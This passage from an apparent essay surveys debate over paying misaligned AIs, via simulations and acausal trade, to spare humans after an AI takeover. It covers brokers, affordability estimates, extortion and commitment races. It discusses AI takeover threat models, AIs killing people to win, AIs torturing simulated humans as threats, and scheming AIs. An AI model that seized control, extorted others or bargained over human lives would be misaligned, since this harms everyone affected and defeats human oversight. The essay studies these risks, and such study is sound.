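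### Finding out what to pay, and whom

To get even a small share, the surviving humans have to offer something the AI wants. Soares pointed out that misaligned AIs won't all want paperclips. Perhaps 1% of humanity's possible futures end with survivors, 1% with paperclips, 1% with giant gold obelisks, and so on for many other outcomes. The survivors would struggle to work out what killed humanity in the other futures.

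Matolcsi suggests that the survivors could run observation simulations of the creation of many misaligned AIs to learn what such AIs want. The survivors don't need to know which AI won in which world, only how common each goal is. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of AI, and one of each has taken over a world. If the survivors make 10 planets' worth of whatever each kind wants, they use 1,000 planets, and each AI gets 10 for the one it gives up. The variety of goals makes no difference as long as the survivors' sample matches reality.

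If the sample doesn't match the real AIs, the survivors waste most of what they offer. Suppose they spread the 1,000 planets over a million kinds of AI that include the 100 real ones. Each real AI then gets a thousandth of a planet and has no reason to cooperate. Soares's entropy objection therefore applies to the offers too. He imagines survivors frantically offering a misaligned AI all sorts of junk, almost none of which it wants. The survivors would therefore gain a great deal from carefully studying how AIs originate, just as a misaligned superintelligence would study the origins of its rivals.

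The buyers also need to know which AIs keep their side of the deal, because if they rewarded every AI, none would have a reason to spare anyone. A thought experiment on the blog Slate Star Codex shows how simulation could replace both the negotiation and the enforcement, without either side sending a message. You simulate a distant partner and learn that it would accept a deal and stick to it. You then think of your terms, which the partner can read in its model of your brain, and check your own model of the partner to see whether it thinks "I agree".

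The buyers' check on whether an AI spared its makers doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose they judge correctly with probability a, and give the AI R planets when they think it spared them. The AI then expects a × R planets if it spares its makers and (1 − a) × R if it doesn't, so sparing them raises its expected reward by (2a − 1) × R. If R is 10 and sparing humans loses the AI one planet in an equally likely real world, the buyers have to be right just over 55% of the time. If R is 100, they have to be right just over 50.5% of the time.

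People disagree about whether this requires detailed simulation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Matolcsi's millions of simulations are a distraction from the underlying trade, which requires only that each side can predict the other. Two agents can sometimes do this by proving things about each other's reasoning, which avoids an endless loop of each simulating the other's simulation of it. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance that someone would have to run simulations anyway, to find out what the AIs want and which of them leave humans alive.

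### An observer with something to sell

A misaligned observer doesn't care about humans, but its simulations may already show that some distant civilizations do, and what those civilizations would give to keep humans alive. If the observer wants paperclips, it could supply what those civilizations want in return for paperclips. For example, it might leave inhabited planets alone when it reaches them, or keep some of its simulations running after they have served their purpose.

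The observer could also act as a broker, rewarding young AIs on the buyers' behalf. Suppose a civilization that wants to help humans knows so little about which AIs exist that nine of every ten planets it gives go to kinds of AI that don't exist. It has to give 20 planets for two to reach the right AI. An observer that knows better which AIs exist could accept five planets' worth of paperclips, give two planets to the AI for sparing its makers, and keep the difference. Some of its simulations would then be incentive simulations, even though the observer still had no interest in humans. It would have to keep them separate from its research, because the rewards would distort the results.

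The broker earns nothing if the buyers can get the same thing elsewhere for less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky makes this point about the idea that humans could pay an AI for their sunlight. He compares it to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. For the sale to happen, Arnault must want a cookie, you must have one, and it must be worth more than $77 to him, but he must also be unable to buy one for less from anyone else. A successful humanity that can simulate the creation of AIs for itself won't pay much for an observer's map.

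The buyers may also have an alternative to saving the humans that takes fewer resources. Habryka argued that a civilization that wants more people to survive the arrival of AI could simulate the Earth and let its inhabitants live, instead of trading with an AI in another world. This doesn't satisfy Matolcsi, who wants his friends and their children in the losing worlds to survive. A commenter under Greenblatt's essay similarly argued that aliens would be useful buyers only if the loss of humans in particular made them sad in a way that creating a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The commenter put the chance that trade with aliens would make an AI care about humans at 5 to 10%.

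### Can anyone afford the price?

In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guessed that about one part in 100 million of all expected resources would be enough to keep people from being killed. He thinks that evolved life may end up controlling half of everything and would care a lot about not being exterminated. Even if it controlled only a thousandth, it could provide that much with one part in 100,000 of its resources. Matolcsi noted that if the universe were divided equally among the people alive today, one part in 100 million would be the shares of 80 people.

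The winners have to give up a larger share of their resources when humanity is less likely to win. If sparing humans takes a fraction c of a misaligned AI's resources, and humanity wins with probability p, the winners have to give up at least c × (1 − p) / p of theirs. Bushnaq's estimate of roughly c / p is nearly the same when p is small. With c at one in a billion, the shares are as follows.

| Chance that humanity wins | Share of the winners' resources |
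| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 38 trillion times everything they have |

The last row uses Soares's example of 75 lucky quantum events, though he doesn't claim that the true number is 2⁻⁷⁵. He argues that giving humanity a 50% chance of success doesn't mean expecting it to succeed in half of the branches of history that start from today. Alignment may be equally hard in every branch, in which case people live in nearly all of them or die in nearly all of them.

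Soares then asked who would give up resources to save us. The people most motivated to do so are those who share our recent past, but if we fail, almost all of them probably failed too. At the other extreme, the rescuers could include every evolved species that succeeded, but they would have an enormous number of other failed civilizations to rescue.

Greenblatt sees the arrangement as insurance, which works best if people join before they know how they will turn out. Soares objected that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of 10. He later argued that, even if alignment is very hard, it would be surprising if AIs took over more than 99.9% of the civilizations that look about as competent as ours does today. He thought the remaining 0.1% could easily bail out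 the rest.

Soares summed up Greenblatt's side with a calculation. If civilizations that survive would spend a millionth of their resources, only one in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times the basic amount to cover distance and fees, each losing civilization still gets a trillionth of its universe. Soares worried that the failures would be too closely correlated for even one in a thousand to survive. If the problem is far beyond Earth's abilities, it is also far beyond those of similar aliens, and pooling with them doesn't help much.

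Matolcsi suggests ways to make the AI less confident that humanity's chances were low. The operators could simulate civilizations even less coordinated than ours, so that an AI in one of them suspects that more competent versions of humanity exist. They could give the simulated AI a smaller universe to conquer, so that a tiny share of the real one looks large by comparison. They could also tamper with its thoughts whenever it tries to calculate how often humans succeed, though Matolcsi isn't sure this would be ethical. An observer would do none of this, since it wants its simulated worlds to resemble real ones.

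Soares also objected that the humans' offer has to look better to the AI than every other deal available. Other bidders usually don't need the Earth in particular, and an AI with 10²⁰ planets can sell them a different one. But their bids still increase what the AI gives up by sparing the Earth. If other buyers would give it three planets' worth of paperclips for any planet, c rises from 1 to 3. An offer of 10 from an equally likely simulation still beats that, but it wouldn't if other buyers offered more than 10. Soares also expects some bidders to buy the wrong outcome for humans, such as giving every human freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive.

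Competition is a bigger problem for Matolcsi's larger request, that an AI concerned only with survival hand over power to a successor aligned with humans. Greenblatt pointed out that if humans can use simulation arguments to persuade an AI to give up its whole universe, everyone else will make the same arguments, and the humans would have to offer nearly what the universe is worth. Matolcsi accepted that this part of the plan was less likely to work.

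By September 2025, Greenblatt had lowered his estimate of how much an AI would give up by keeping humans alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Keeping only scanned copies of people's brains might take a trillionth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared slightly or because someone else made it worthwhile. But he sees a 20% chance that such a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be impatient, or be racing other AIs it couldn't coordinate with. It might also never get around to keeping humans alive, as people and organizations often neglect things that are easy but unimportant to them.

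Even so, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Much of this risk comes from the takeover itself, when killing people may help the AI win and a small reward for sparing them won't stop it. He doesn't claim to know how simulations would affect any of this, and calls the possibility that we are in one a huge complication. His later figures make it look easier to compensate an AI for sparing people, but they don't settle whether an AI would ever receive a credible offer.

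### When the buyer becomes the victim

A civilization that would give up resources to keep humans alive would probably also do so to stop someone from hurting them. An observer that has learned what others value can therefore use that knowledge for extortion as well as trade. It could create humans and threaten to torture them unless a distant civilization made paperclips, or it could threaten to destroy what a rival AI cares about. Greenblatt notes that an AI might carry out such threats against humans on behalf of another power that gave it something in return, and that the result would probably be worse than death.

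A threat differs from an offer in that refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other, usually because the threatener does something it would otherwise have no reason to do. Matolcsi tries to keep his scheme an offer. Its operators would give even uncooperative AIs a server to run on where possible, partly for moral reasons and partly so that AIs won't treat the scheme as a threat and refuse on principle.

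An AI can benefit from a policy of refusing threats, even though refusing looks foolish once a threat has been made. Suppose an observer can spend one planet preparing a threat and two more carrying it out. It demands 10 planets from a victim that would lose 30 if the observer went ahead. A victim that considers the matter only after the threat arrives will hand over 10 planets to avoid losing 30, and the observer will gain nine overall. If the observer knows that the victim never gives in, it expects a threat to lose it one planet, or three if it carries the threat out, so it leaves the victim alone and the victim keeps its 10 planets.

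The policy of refusing fails if too many extortionists go ahead anyway, out of spite or because they have misjudged the victim. In the example, refusing is better on average as long as fewer than a third of them do. An AI that firmly refuses has a reason to welcome observers, because one that has simulated it accurately will know that threatening it is useless. An AI that gives in has a reason to avoid them, because the observer will see that threats work on it, and so may everyone else who simulates it.

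An extortionist can try to get around such a policy by committing first to carry out its threats whatever the victim does. Refusing then no longer makes it back down, so the victim would have wanted to commit to refusing even earlier, and so on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a commitment race, a term it takes from a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, and warns that the ability to make believable promises may bring the ability to make believable threats. Two AIs that dispute 200 units might each commit to accepting nothing less than 120 before learning that the other has done the same. They then have to fight, although both would have preferred an even split.

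Generous commitments can also go wrong, because others can adapt to them. If humans committed to reward every AI that spared its makers, they might encourage AIs to take over to collect the reward. To prevent this, Matolcsi adds a rule that if a capable AI in one of his simulations chooses not to scheme and lets humans align it, the operators save a copy of it from before training changed its values. They later revive the copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then gave up power.

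*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to make threats less harmful without refusing to give in to them. The designers give an AI an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object, and make it care about this exactly as much as about the thing they want to protect. An extortionist then does just as well by threatening the worthless object, and if it carries out the threat, nothing of value is lost. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't make the extortionist worse off, so it has less reason to resist the change. But the extortionist has to believe that the AI really cares about the object. A distant observer that can simulate the AI could check this, while one with only a rough model might go on threatening humans.

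Several people therefore advised Matolcsi not to promise too much. One commenter wrote that acausal trade is potentially very scary, and that he should commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme once humanity has a superintelligence to help. Habryka warned that mature superintelligences may retaliate against anyone who tries to fool young ones. Matolcsi answered that he was offering the AIs a deal that benefits them and didn't want to trick or threaten anybody. Greenblatt thought a commitment was needed only under fairly narrow assumptions, and that making clear what humans were likely to reward would be enough.

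Matolcsi agreed that a blanket promise would be dangerous if nobody had worked out how to handle blackmail. But he also didn't want to leave the decision entirely to his future self, who might decide after careful thought, once he and his friends were safe, that 10 planets were too much to give up for strangers in a lost world. He suggested promising to carry out the scheme unless it turned out to have serious additional downsides, or its advantages and disadvantages no longer looked as they did in 2024. A young AI would then have to guess how the survivors had judged the danger of extortion before it could rely on receiving the planets.
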